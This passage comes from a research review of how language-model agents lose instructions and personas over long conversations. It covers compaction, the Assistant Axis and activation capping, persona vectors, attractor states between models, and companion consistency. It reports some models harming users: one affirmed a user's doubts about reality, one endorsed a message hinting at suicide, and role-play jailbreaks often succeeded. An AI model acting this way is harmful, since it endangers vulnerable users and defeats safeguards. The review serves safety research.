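A rule can also appear to last because the agent would have behaved that way without it. Huang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-IF*, checked for this by running tasks without the rule, and supplemented these checks with their own labels. In 60 coding tasks, twelve models followed between 72.1% and 85.9% of all rules, but only 66.1% to 78.6% of the rules that went against their defaults, an average difference of 5.8 points. The overall score includes the rules against the defaults, which supplied 52% of its verdicts, so the difference between those rules and the rest must be larger, about 12 points (5.8 / 0.48).

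In a long session, an agent that has stopped using its instruction file will still follow every rule that matches its habits. Anyone monitoring the session can detect the problem by checking the rules the agent would break without the file.

In a smaller test, Huang and colleagues gave nine models conflicting rules from different places. The models favoured system prompts, project files and the user's instructions over the descriptions of tools and skills (reusable sets of instructions for particular jobs). A rule's position in the context did not explain this preference. Developers therefore have reason to put an important rule in the project file rather than in the description of the tool it concerns, at least if another instruction might contradict it.

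Some agents can also write these files. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of the source code of coding agents, describes a tool in Cline that creates rule files and one in Gemini CLI that adds notes to a file called GEMINI.md. Both agents load the files into the system prompts of later sessions, so an agent's output in one session becomes part of its instructions in the next. If the agent records a mistaken rule, every later session will start with that mistake, with the authority of a system prompt.

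### Instructions that exist only in the conversation

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) points out that in real sessions, much of the context consists of user instructions that aren't recorded anywhere else. If the compaction summary leaves one out, the agent has no other source for it. Benchmarks that state the whole task at the start could therefore make compaction look safer than it is in daily work.

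*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) examines what happens to side constraints, which are rules about how to do a task rather than what to achieve. In its example, the summary of an email-sorting session omits the user's constraint and describes the job only as deleting promotional and spam messages. An agent could follow that summary exactly and still delete something the user had told it to keep. To prevent this, the researchers built an extractor that stores constraints separately from the summary, much as Hong and colleagues' system kept standing instructions word for word.

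Such a record also helps when the developer works out the instructions during the session. *When the Specification Emerges* (2026) had Claude Code and Codex implement methods from 20 research papers. The agents received the specification either in full at the start or in parts over the session. Claude Code's implementation was more faithful with the full specification in 16 of the 20 cases, and Codex's was in 14. ProjectGuard, an external record of the specification, closed 90% of the gap in faithfulness for Claude Code. The number of fully faithful components rose from 118 to 181, and severe failures fell from 72 to 49.

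However, a record outside the conversation has to be kept up to date. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) describes the opposite of forgetting, in which agents follow an outdated instruction file even when it contradicts the project's current code.

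## Therapy-like and philosophical conversations

Training gives a model a default persona, which it can drift from even when nobody has assigned it a role. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues tracked this drift in the model's hidden states as well as in its replies. Conversations about coding and writing kept three open models close to their default persona, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical conversations about AI moved them away from it. Holding the hidden states near the default made harmful replies much rarer. The study didn't test how long an assigned persona lasts, and later work has found behaviour that stays the same when the hidden states return to the default.

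### Finding the direction

The models were Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to help draw up 275 roles, from editor and consultant to ghost and leviathan, with five system prompts for each. They also prepared 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how the speaker views people who take credit for others' work. Pairing every prompt with every question gave 1,200 replies per role.

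A judge model sorted the replies by whether the model had taken on the role fully, partly or not at all. For each role with enough usable replies, the researchers averaged the model's hidden states at a middle layer over all the tokens of those replies. This average is the role vector, a list of numbers that represents the model playing that role. They made a vector for the default persona in the same way, using answers given with no system prompt or a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself".

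Principal component analysis then found the directions in which the roles varied most. The main direction ranked the roles in nearly the same order in all three models, with roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant at one end and bards, ghosts and tricksters at the other. The default persona was near the evaluator end, only 3% of the way in from the most extreme role. On the next nine directions, it was somewhere in the middle.

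The Assistant Axis is a simpler version of this direction. Lu and colleagues computed it by taking the average hidden state of the default persona and subtracting the average for all fully played roles.

Part of the axis seems to exist before assistant training. When the researchers pushed base models, which have not had this training, towards the assistant end, the models completed "My job is to" with more supportive and professional roles and fewer religious ones. This fits the theory in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) that a model first learns to simulate many characters and later training selects and refines one of them.

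### Measuring a position on the axis

Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how the measurement works. Suppose the average default reply has the hidden state (10, 5) and the average role-played reply has (2, −1). The difference is (8, 6), which has a length of 10, so an arrow of length 1 in the same direction is **v** = (0.8, 0.6). The projection of a hidden state **h** onto the axis is:

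*p* = **h** · **v** = 0.8*h*₁ + 0.6*h*₂

The default reply has a projection of 0.8 · 10 + 0.6 · 5 = 11, and the average role-played reply has a projection of 1. Replies at (6, 2) and (3, 6) both have a projection of 6, halfway between those two values, although their hidden states are quite different. The projection shows how close a reply is to the default persona but not which other character the model may be playing.

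### Four subjects of conversation

The drift experiment covered coding, writing, therapy-like talk and the philosophy of AI. The researchers invented five users for each subject and gave each user 20 topics, which made 100 conversations per subject of up to 15 turns each (a turn here seems to be a full round). Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each played the users in separate runs, and people read the transcripts to check that they sounded natural. The models under test had no system prompt.

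The models' average projection fell much further during therapy-like and philosophical conversations than during coding and writing, where it slipped a little but stayed within the default persona's usual range. This happened in all three models, whichever model played the user, so one simulated user's habits can't explain it.

A fading system prompt can't explain the drift either, because there wasn't one. Li and colleagues attributed drift to the prompt's shrinking share of attention, but here the persona was built into the model's weights and was equally present in every round. So the cause must be in the conversation, either in the user's messages or in the model's own earlier replies.

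### Which messages move the model

Lu and colleagues turned 15,000 user messages into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and used them to predict where the model's next reply would fall on the axis. The latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. They conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on where it was before.

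That conclusion goes a little beyond the figures. An embedding also encodes a conversation's subject, such as software or grief, and the average position differs by subject, so part of the 53% to 77% may reflect only that. One would also expect the 10% if a user keeps writing similar messages, because the model then moves little between replies and most of the movement is noise.

Sorting the messages into groups gave more specific evidence. Replies stayed near the default persona after:

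- requests for a bounded task, such as a checklist
- technical questions
- requests to edit or refine a text
- practical how-to questions

They moved away after:

- demands that the model reflect on itself, such as the complaint "You're still hedging"
- demands that it describe what its experience is like
- requests for writing in a particular voice
- disclosures of emotional vulnerability

The type of request therefore also matters within a subject. Asking for a tighter paragraph and asking for a rougher, more ironic voice are both requests for writing help, but only the second tends to move the model away from the default.

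Ordinary requests can also move a model back toward its default persona. In one conversation, the first message told Qwen to play a character who helps with financial crime, and Qwen's projection dropped immediately. Questions about the character's background lowered it further, while requests for explanations raised it. After enough explanations, the projection returned to the default range, and Qwen, which had consistently complied before, refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs.

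The earlier conversation also seems to matter, at least in some models. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's hidden state into simpler components called features. They found features that were active when a small Gemma or Llama model spoke as a character and mostly inactive when it spoke as the assistant. They call the state in which these features are active Immersive Simulation Mode. This state occasionally appeared in the assistant's own replies after the user expressed strong emotion, and the assistant might then become theatrical and add stage directions.

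In a pilot test, another model played the user for ten rounds, starting from 12 emotional messages or 12 neutral ones. In the emotional conversations, Gemma was in the immersive state from its first reply, while Llama started at zero and reached the level typical of an assigned persona by about the fourth. Neutral conversations had almost no effect on either model. Gemma's immediate reaction is unsurprising, because Danilov and colleagues chose the emotional messages from those that had produced strong activations, including six that had already made Gemma theatrical. Llama's gradual change is more informative. The conversations were emotional from the first message, so unless the simulated user became more intense, the accumulating conversation must have contributed.

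### From drift to harmful replies

Moving away from the default isn't harmful in itself. To test whether it makes harm more likely, Lu and colleagues had Qwen, Llama and Gemma answer a harmless question in one of the 275 roles, then asked a harmful one. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, and roles near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. The correlations in the three models were 0.39 to 0.52, so distance accounted for only 15% to 27% of the variation between roles. For example, an angel and a demon were about equally far from the default, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

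The researchers also describe conversations in which a model drifted without an attack. In one, a simulated user pressed Qwen about whether it was conscious. Qwen hedged at first but later told the user, whose family had become worried, "You're not losing touch with reality." In another, Llama presented itself as having a special bond with a distressed user and eventually endorsed a message that hinted at suicide. The projection fell during both conversations. These are chosen examples with simulated users, so they show that such failures can happen but not how often.

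### Activation capping

Activation capping sets a floor under the projection. (Researchers also call hidden states activations.) It works as follows:

1. Before the model is used, the researchers compute the projections of the replies they collected earlier, both default and role-played, and choose a floor, *τ*, from that distribution.
2. While the model is running, software computes the projection *p* for every token in a range of middle to late layers.
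3. If *p* is at or above *τ*, the software leaves the hidden state alone.
4. If *p* is below *τ*, the software adds just enough of the axis to bring it up to *τ*.

As a formula:

**h**′ = **h** + max(*τ* − *p*, 0) · **v**

The reply at (6, 2) from the earlier example has a projection of 6. If *τ* is 9, the software adds 3 · (0.8, 0.6) = (2.4, 1.8), giving a new hidden state of (8.4, 3.8) with a projection of 9. The reply at (3, 6) becomes (5.4, 7.8), also with a projection of 9. The two hidden states still differ by as much as before, because capping changes only the part along the axis.

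Setting *τ* at the 25th percentile gave the best results. This percentile is apparently measured from the assistant end, since default replies lie near that end and their average was also at about the 25th percentile. If so, the floor is close to the default persona's average position, and many ordinary replies must fall below it. Anthropic's *assistant axis*, a summary of the research for general readers, calls the method "light-touch" because it intervenes only outside the normal range, but the floor appears to be stricter than that suggests.

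The researchers capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They tested both models on 1,100 prompts that combine a harmful request with a character likely to grant it. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% according to the paper, and by "roughly 50%" according to Anthropic. Without capping, such attacks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models. A 60% cut would leave success rates of 26% to 35%.

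Capping did not lower scores on four tests covering instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence, and a few scores rose slightly. However, the researchers tried many combinations of layers and floors and used these same tests to choose the best one, which tends to make the result look better than it should. Most of the test questions are also bounded tasks, which keep a model near its default persona even without capping. Tests of fiction or long emotional conversations would be more likely to reveal any damage.

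The 60% figure is for deliberate attacks, not gradual drift. The evidence on drift is a handful of replayed conversations, in which the researchers sent the same user messages to a capped model. Capped Qwen gave measured answers about consciousness and did not encourage the user's beliefs. Capped Llama recognised the signs of serious distress and suggested seeking contact with other people. In a real conversation, the user would have reacted to these better replies, so the later messages might have been different.

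Capping may also need a separate calibration for each language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt the axis for Qwen 3 32B in 31 languages. Their English version, made from only 30 roles and 50 questions, closely matched the original, with a cosine similarity of 0.964 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Its similarity to the axes for other languages ranged from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili. Two separate runs in Swahili had a similarity of 0.89, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the low figure, though nobody checked the machine translations.

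Qwen's average default state was below the English floor in all 30 other languages. Capping would therefore change the model's hidden states even when it was behaving normally, and the change would be largest in languages with the least text on the web. Yoo and colleagues measured where the default states fell but did not run capped conversations, so the effect on the replies is unknown.

### Does the position cause the behaviour?

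The correlation between position and harm doesn't show whether position causes harm, because a prompt to play a demon both moves the hidden state and instructs the model to behave demonically. Steering is a better test because it changes the hidden state without changing the prompt. When Lu and colleagues steered the models away from the assistant end, the models took on roles more completely. For example, when Qwen was told that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it normally replied that Alibaba had developed it, but with steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Steering towards the assistant end reduced harmful replies to the attacks.

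Yoo and colleagues found the same effect on harmful replies with a different attack and nine languages. Steering Qwen towards the assistant end lowered the share of replies that gave useful help with a harmful request from 51% to 23%, and steering away from that end raised the share to 58%. The position on the axis therefore affects whether a model goes along with a harmful character.

That influence doesn't extend to all behaviour that changes with the position. In *ContextEcho*, steering Qwen 3 32B after a long coding session brought the projection back to the default, but the model still didn't answer personal questions like a default assistant. *Social Priors* (2026) examined versions of Qwen further trained on descriptions of AI users. All of them had moved away from the assistant end, but capping with the published settings didn't change how much they endorsed the claims from their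 training. In the pilot by Danilov and colleagues, Llama repeated safety refusals in three emotional conversations even though its immersive features were active.

The axis may affect how readily a model becomes another character, while opinions and learned beliefs may depend on other parts of the hidden state. If so, a fall in the projection onto the axis is a reason to look at the conversation, but raising the projection may not improve the replies.

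*ContextEcho* also presents its coding sessions as the opposite of Lu and colleagues' stable coding chats. The two results conflict less than this suggests, because Lu and colleagues measured replies to coding requests, while *ContextEcho* interrupted the work with questions about the model's tastes and feelings. Those questions resemble the messages that made models drift in the philosophical conversations.

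### What this means for an assigned character

For an assigned persona such as Gaston, a rise in the model's projection on the axis could mean that the character is fading, because a model that plays him well should be far from the assistant end. Requests that stabilise the default persona would then weaken this one. This fits the finding of Luz de Araujo and colleagues that characters faded sooner in task conversations than in interviews. In both studies, models moved towards the kind of speaker that the user's messages called for. But no one measured the projection in the hundred-round conversations of the persona study, so the link is only an inference.

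The axis would also miss some failures. If Gaston gradually turned into a different boastful character, the projection might not change, just as the hidden states (6, 2) and (3, 6) had the same projection.

Assigned personas may be especially prone to fade because they never fully replace the assistant. Danilov and colleagues had Gemma play a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog. A feature that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of replies from the assistant and from each of the four characters. Characters in stories Gemma wrote mostly lacked such assistant features. *ANIMASK* reached a similar conclusion from behaviour, finding that the model's default limited what a character did when the persona called for a different decision. Because the model is still partly the assistant while it plays a character, a plain request may need to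 change little to bring back the assistant's manner.

### Would capping get in the way of role-play?

Capping would probably weaken some characters, though nobody has measured how much. Its floor is near the default persona's typical position, so the software would keep pushing a ghost or a trickster towards the assistant. Anthropic reports that steering in that direction made models more resistant to role-playing prompts. But capped Qwen still took on the role in the financial crime conversation, and either refused the harmful requests or suggested ethical alternatives. Because capping leaves the rest of the hidden state alone, a character's vocabulary and subject matter might survive better than the model's immersion in the role.

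Capping should affect professional roles least, because consultants and tutors are already near the assistant end. A company that runs a study helper or a support line could therefore cap its model with little change to the persona. A company that sells interactive fiction would need a lower floor or none, and would have to prevent harmful replies another way. None of the four capability tests measured how well a model plays a character, so a developer would have to check that separately.

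### Persona vectors

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), on which Lu and colleagues built, describes a method better suited to an assigned role. It finds a direction for one named trait, such as sycophancy, instead of one for closeness to the assistant. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the procedure. A language model receives a description of the trait and writes pairs of system prompts, one meant to elicit the trait and one meant to suppress it. The target model answers questions under both, and the persona vector is the difference between its average hidden states under the two kinds of prompt.

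Developers can steer a model with this vector, for example by subtracting it to weaken the trait. If they add the vector for an unwanted trait during further training, the training itself shifts the model less in that direction, so the model is less likely to acquire the trait. They can also use the vector to flag training examples that are likely to change the model's personality.

Monitoring may be the most useful application for long conversations. The projection at the last token of the prompt predicts how strongly the trait will appear in the reply before the model starts writing, whereas the monitor in the simulated student experiment could react only after the student had slipped. With a vector for giving away answers, for example, software could send a tutor a reminder just before it was likely to give one away.

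This requires access to the model's hidden states, which customers of closed models don't have. It also requires a trait that a pair of prompts can switch on and off. That is easier for flattery than for everything that makes Gaston recognisable, though a developer could combine several vectors, as later work described in the textbook did with the Big Five traits. The textbook also reports that training a character into a model's weights is more robust than prompting and works better than steering, so a company that needs one persona in every conversation may do better to train it in.

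## Models that talk to each other without a human

A user's messages can move a model away from its default persona or back towards it. When two models talk only to each other, there are no user messages to do this, and the conversation often ends in a style typical of those models. The models may also follow a side or role assigned in the system prompt less closely as the conversation continues.

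### Debates on twenty topics

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models debate 20 topics, such as zoos, the death penalty and tuition-free college, for 20 turns each. The system prompt set the debate in an online forum and told one model to support the proposal and the other to oppose it. The instruction assigning each side was only a sentence or two long and began "Intrinsically, you believe in this viewpoint". Models debated either a copy of themselves (self-play) or a different model (mixed play). Seven models took part in both types of debate, while Claude Opus 4.5 debated only itself, for 10 turns.

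Ko and Geiping compared the debates by turning each reply into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that work like coordinates, so that replies with similar content lie close together. They then subtracted the average embedding for the topic, since otherwise all the replies about zoos would cluster together whichever model wrote them. With only two coordinates, for example, a reply at (6, 4) on a topic whose average is (5, 2) would move to (1, 2).

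The self-play debates started close together and moved apart, and each model's final replies tended towards their own region. Ko and Geiping call these regions "attractor-like", after the mathematical term for a state that a system keeps settling into. Repeated runs of selected debates also ended in similar regions. The models still separated when Ko and Geiping replaced the supporter and opposer with two neutral "discussants", so the assigned sides don't explain the pattern.

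### How separate the regions are

To compute their basin separation score, Ko and Geiping take the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of its nearest rival, then divide it by the spread of the model's own final replies around their centre. They interpret a score above one to mean that the rival is further away than the model's own spread. All eight models scored above one, from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

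However, this score can't fall below 1. Suppose two models both end at −1 in one debate and at 1 in another. The four squared distances between their replies are 0, 4, 4 and 0, which average 2. Each model's own spread is 1, so the score is 2 even though their regions overlap completely. In general, the score equals 1 plus the rival's average squared distance from the model's centre, divided by the model's own spread. Four of the eight models scored below 2, so for each of them, the nearest rival's replies had a smaller average squared distance from the model's centre than the model's own replies did.

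The silhouette score is a fairer test. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether replies lie closer to others from the same model than to those from the nearest other model. The score was 0.066, which is weak clustering but more than chance would produce. The models seem to have characteristic end regions, but these overlap a good deal and are broad. In five of the eight models, replies on different topics were further apart at the end than at the start, whereas a strict attractor would have drawn them together.

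### Which models influence their partners

In mixed play, the debaters usually ended closer together than the same two models did in self-play, and the gap was 23.6% smaller on average. To find out which model had moved, Ko and Geiping drew a line from each model's self-play endpoint to its partner's and measured the model's pull, which is how far along that line it ended in mixed play. A pull of 0 means the partner made no difference along that line, and a pull of 1 means the model moved all the way to the partner's usual endpoint.

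Claude Haiku 4.5 moved the least, with an average pull of 0.27. The table shows how much further each partner moved towards Haiku than Haiku moved towards it.

| Haiku's partner | Difference in pull | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | 0.54 | 0.43 to 0.64 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.51 | 0.45 to 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.48 | 0.37 to 0.60 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.26 | 0.14 to 0.40 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.04 | −0.09 to 0.18 |

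Haiku therefore had a clear advantage over four partners but not over Qwen. GPT-4.1 nano had the largest pull, 0.67, but its only partner was GPT-4o mini, so there is little evidence that other partners would influence it as easily.

Some pull would appear even if the models ignored each other. If a self-play debate happens to end unusually far from the partner's endpoint, a second debate will probably end closer to it, whoever the partner is. This effect inflates the measured pull most for models whose endings vary a lot. It is unlikely to explain Haiku's advantage over GPT-4o mini and Gemini, because their endings varied less than Haiku's.

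A judge model's ratings suggest that models picked up habits from their partners. In self-play, Haiku scored highest for commenting on the conversation itself, at 0.33 out of 1, followed by Qwen at 0.12. Other models made more such comments when they debated Haiku. GPT-4o mini and Qwen were among the models that most increased flattery in their partners. No prompt included instructions to do either, whereas agents in the 2024 self-chat test picked up behaviour specified in their partner's system prompt.

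### Whether the assigned sides survived

After every turn, each debater also rated its agreement with statements about the topic from 1 to 5. The Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards neutral whichever side they were assigned, and some GPT debaters assigned to oppose became more supportive. Grok held an extreme position throughout, even though its replies as supporter and as opposer became similar in the embedding space. An assigned opinion can therefore survive while the style converges.

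The debaters' agreement with the previous message also rose, from 0.28 in the first few turns to 0.69 in the last few, on a scale from −1 to 1. This isn't necessarily a failure to follow instructions, because the prompt assigned each debater a belief and asked for thoughtful contributions but didn't forbid concessions. A person with the same instructions might also soften after hearing good arguments. A prompt that told the debaters never to concede would better test whether the instruction itself lasts.

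### Gratitude, emoji and silence

The best-known example of where these conversations end up comes from Claude Opus 4. In its May 2025 system card, a report published with the model, Anthropic described connecting two copies with minimal prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness and their own existence. They then moved on to lavish thanks and spiritual or poetic language, and by turn 30 most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity. Many included Sanskrit, strings of emoji or nearly empty messages. Across 200 conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per transcript, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

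Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said it had not trained the model to behave this way. The agents running its office shop sometimes reached a similar state overnight. But when the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually once they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other and before they reached the spiritual stage.

Later Claude models behave differently. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of several models, again with an open-ended prompt. The bliss state appeared in 32% of conversations with Opus 4.1 and in none with models from the 4.5 generation onwards. 66% of Sonnet 4.6's conversations and 57% of Opus 4.6's shrank to exchanges of single emoji. Mythos Preview usually stayed coherent, but 55% of its conversations ended with the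 two copies repeatedly discussing their inability to finish.

Haiku 4.5 most often talked about the conversation itself, the main topic in half of its conversations. It had the same habit in Ko and Geiping's debates, despite very different prompts, which supports the idea that at least some of these tendencies come from the model rather than the set-up.

Conversations between other companies' models have their own end states. *models have some pretty funny attractor states* (2026), an informal study, paired copies of the same model for 30-turn conversations, using five open-ended starting prompts. GPT-5.2 tended to design frameworks and procedures, while Grok drifted into strings of loosely connected words.

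### Paraphrases that alternate

A loop can settle into a pattern even without a growing transcript. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase a sentence, then repeatedly paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds. Each version mostly resembled the one from two rounds earlier. In one example about the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate, GPT-4o mini alternated between calling it a "safeguard" against "dominating the minority" and a "protection" against "overpowering the minority".

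They measured this with a periodicity score:

*τ* = 1 − average of *d*(*T*ᵢ, *T*ᵢ₋₂)

Here *T*ᵢ is the version after round *i*, and *d* is the share of the text that would have to change to turn one version into the other. A score of 1 means every version is identical to the one from two rounds earlier. For English sentences, GPT-4o mini scored 0.83, GPT-4o 0.81 and Llama 3 70B 0.60. Paraphrases of one sentence always share some words, so the score alone doesn't prove there is a cycle. The better evidence is that versions from even rounds resembled each other more than they resembled versions from odd rounds.

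The two-step pattern probably arises because paraphrasing is reversible: if B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B. Over the rounds, the models became more confident in their next version, and the previous version became easier to recover from it. Translating back and forth gave a similar cycle, with a score of 0.87. The researchers generated ten candidates in each round and kept the most probable, which may have strengthened the effect.

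The cycle persisted when Wang and colleagues switched at random between four differently worded prompts and when they alternated between four models. In every round the model received the instruction again and saw only the latest version of the text, so neither the prompt's weakening influence nor a long history of the model's own replies can explain the cycle. A model can stay on task when its instruction is repeated and still produce output with little variety.

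### Amplification and the default character

One explanation is that small tendencies grow as each model responds to the other. *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, a 2025 post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, compares the Claude conversations with games in which AI repeatedly remakes an image until it becomes a caricature. One copy thanks the other a little more warmly than the situation calls for, and the other responds more warmly still. If each message were 10% more effusive than the last, the thirtieth would be about 16 times as effusive as the first, though a human participant would probably change the subject long before then.

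Amplification explains why the change is gradual and why ending a conversation early prevents the last stage. It doesn't explain why Opus 4 became spiritual while GPT-5.2 designed procedures. It also doesn't apply to every tendency, since when Ko and Geiping's models debated as neutral discussants, their opinions settled at a level typical of each model instead of growing more extreme.

The second explanation is the model's default persona. Ko and Geiping cite the blogger nostalgebraist's argument that companies never fully specify the assistant character, so models fill the gaps with patterns from their training. A prompt such as "You have complete freedom" adds almost nothing to that character, and there is no user to respond to, so the model falls back on whatever its training reinforced most. This would explain why the end states differ between models and why they changed between generations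 of Claude under similar prompts.

The two explanations are compatible, since training could supply the tendency and the conversation could amplify it. An author comment on *models have some pretty funny attractor states* suggests a third explanation, that strange conversations gradually undo the effects of assistant training and the model goes back to writing as it did before. Some of the evidence for this comes from OLMo, an open model with published training checkpoints. An early checkpoint from its assistant training repeated itself heavily. But in every run, a later checkpoint from the same training stage ended up repeating polite assistant phrases word for word in a two-step loop, which looks more like an effect of assistant training than a loss of it.

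### What a task or a detailed role changes

If a thin instruction leaves room for the default character, a concrete task or a fuller role should leave less, and there is some evidence that it does. In automated safety tests that gave Opus 4 a specific task or role, it reached the bliss state within 50 turns in about 13% of conversations, far less often than in open-ended ones. But in those tests it was often talking to an auditor trying to provoke bad behaviour rather than to a copy of itself, so the task may not explain the whole difference. The task also has to come from outside the conversation, since Mythos Preview and other Claude models sometimes invented a small project to work on together but abandoned it within a few turns.

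*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) tested the effect of freedom more directly by having Llama 3 8B repeatedly rewrite texts under instructions that asked for anything from "very minor" to "radical" changes. End states were generally stronger when the instructions allowed more change. This suggests that a narrow task leaves less room for a model's own tendencies, though the experiment involved rewriting rather than conversation.

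Forbidding the end state in the system prompt may only delay it. In the informal study, the researcher gave two copies of GPT-5.2 a prompt that banned frameworks, code, version numbers and similar things, and asked them to talk like a person. The conversation began normally, but by turn 22 the copies were again building a decision procedure. With climbing as the assigned topic and no bans, they ended up repeating the same lines about climbing grades. With both, they stayed on climbing in all three runs, although the discussion was very technical. The combination seems to have worked better than either part alone, but the evidence is a handful of runs with one model.

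In the largest test of more detailed roles, Shekkizhar and colleagues studied negotiating agents and found that some agents playing customers began to talk like the seller. The agents had a clear task, such as booking a hotel room within a budget, yet between 5% and 70% of completed sales conversations contained a role swap, depending on the model. On average, the swap first appeared around the eighth turn. The researchers wrote the role at three levels of detail. The shortest version said only that the agent was a customer, and the longest added that it was not responsible for the hotel's revenue. More detail helped somewhat overall, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still lost its role in 64% to 73% of conversations.

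Models playing customers lost their role more often than those playing sellers. The researchers suggest this is because training data contains more examples of the business side. That would fit the default-persona explanation, since a seller who answers questions and offers options resembles a helpful assistant. GPT-4o swapped roles in 58% of car sales but 17% of supply-chain deals, and most models never did so in doctor-patient conversations. Roles that differ clearly in knowledge and authority may be easier to keep apart.

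A swap rarely stopped the agents from completing a transaction. About 93% of all conversations ended in one, so a company that counted only bookings would not notice that its customer agent had started arguing for the hotel.

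## Simulated people and AI companions

The main task of a simulated patient or an AI companion is to stay in role, whereas an agent that books hotel rooms can lose its role and still complete the booking. Researchers often check whether a model has kept its persona by asking it about itself, but its answers can stay the same while its behaviour in free conversation changes. Training can make a model keep to its persona much more closely, but few of these studies test whether that also makes it more like a person.

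### An audit of companion characters

Companion apps give users a character to return to for weeks or months. *Best Friends, Not Forever* (Venkit, Prabhakar and colleagues, July 2026) presents ANCHOR, an audit of whether such characters stay consistent. The audit covered 2,008 conversations with 27 personas, using four models, nine interaction schedules and three memory settings.

One test combined a 102-item questionnaire with judgments of individual turns, so the character's answers about itself can be compared with its conduct. The other asked about the companion and user's shared history. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports average accuracy of 44.4% on the history questions and near-chance recall of the user's state in all three memory settings. Scores varied between models and between the facets tested, and no memory setting consistently fixed the problem.

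A companion can score poorly on the history questions without its persona drifting. For example, it can forget that the user lost a job and still talk exactly as it did on the first day. But a good close friend would remember the job loss, so for this kind of persona, remembering the user is part of the role.

Memory seems to help more with the character's own traits. The periodic updates that Lin and colleagues tested on fictional characters helped most with style and knowledge. The researchers also had seven agents play Werewolf, a game of accusation and bluffing, for 100 turns. The updates reduced GPT-4o mini's drift from its assigned Big Five traits, from 0.036 to 0.008. They also helped two of the other three models, while the third, Gemini 2.5 Flash, drifted very little with or without them. These results don't contradict ANCHOR's, because keeping track of a character's traits doesn't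 require remembering what a user said last month.

Behnam and colleagues released 27,218 messages from ten people's relationships with an AI companion, lasting up to 120 days. These conversations give some idea of how often a companion's bad memory matters. In a random sample of 1,169 of the users' messages, only about 40 (3.4%) needed anything from outside the current thread. When a message did depend on an earlier one, the earlier one was typically 2,157 messages back. A companion with a poor memory could therefore seem fine for days and then fail badly.

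More memory can also do harm. When Behnam and colleagues labelled the same earlier messages "memories" instead of "earlier messages", models brought up the past more often, by 10 to 14 percentage points, even when nothing in the conversation called for it.

### What a character says about itself and what it does

Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) found that models described an assigned persona stably when asked about it but expressed it less in free conversation. One likely reason is that a questionnaire names the trait. A model asked whether it often loses focus can find the answer in its persona instruction, which is still in the context. When a friend asks about a group project, the question doesn't mention focus, so the model has to bring it up unprompted. The same gap appears with ordinary instructions, where Zhu and Yuan's models could usually state a rule they had just broken.

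An agent's behaviour can also return to its persona while the agent still doesn't speak of the persona as itself. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) found this in some continuously running agents after they had lost the system-level text that defined their persona. An observer who judged only their behaviour would have missed the change in how they spoke of themselves.

These failures depended on whether the persona text was present, not on how long the exchange was. When the researchers kept the text in every turn, none of 20 runs failed, and going from 1 to 15 repeated exchanges did not make failure more likely. Losing the text didn't always cause failure, either. None of 20 sessions failed when they resumed without it after a conversation with a person in which the persona was prominent. The transcript itself was apparently enough to maintain the persona, as the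 French text was in Xiang's experiment.

A companion's description of itself may not reflect what its memory system has done. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) describes a study in which users of a companion called Lita read a short first-person self-portrait and rated statements about its character. Claude Opus 4.6 had drafted the portrait from a memory store that was supposed to hold Lita's developing story about itself, and a researcher had revised the draft. Four months later, an audit found that the mechanism for adding to the store had never run.

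*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) proposes a way to measure the gap between how a persona describes itself and how it behaves. The persona first answers an 18-item questionnaire on six aspects of personality, five times in shuffled order. It then chooses what to do in a set of scenarios and writes free answers to 18 prompts. A judge model scores the free answers. The paper measures consistency by correlating the six questionnaire scores with the six scores from each of the other two tests.

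This correlation would miss a persona that fades evenly. Suppose the questionnaire scores are 5, 4, 2, 5, 1 and 4, and in the scenarios each score moves halfway to the neutral value of 3, giving 4, 3.5, 2.5, 4, 2 and 3.5. The persona has lost half its strength, but the correlation is still 1. A test for drift would also have to compare the size of the scores.

*ANIMASK* interviews its characters and analyses the decisions only of those whose traits and relationships still come through in their answers. This separates cases where the model can no longer describe the character from cases where it can but doesn't act accordingly.

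### How history can make answers more consistent

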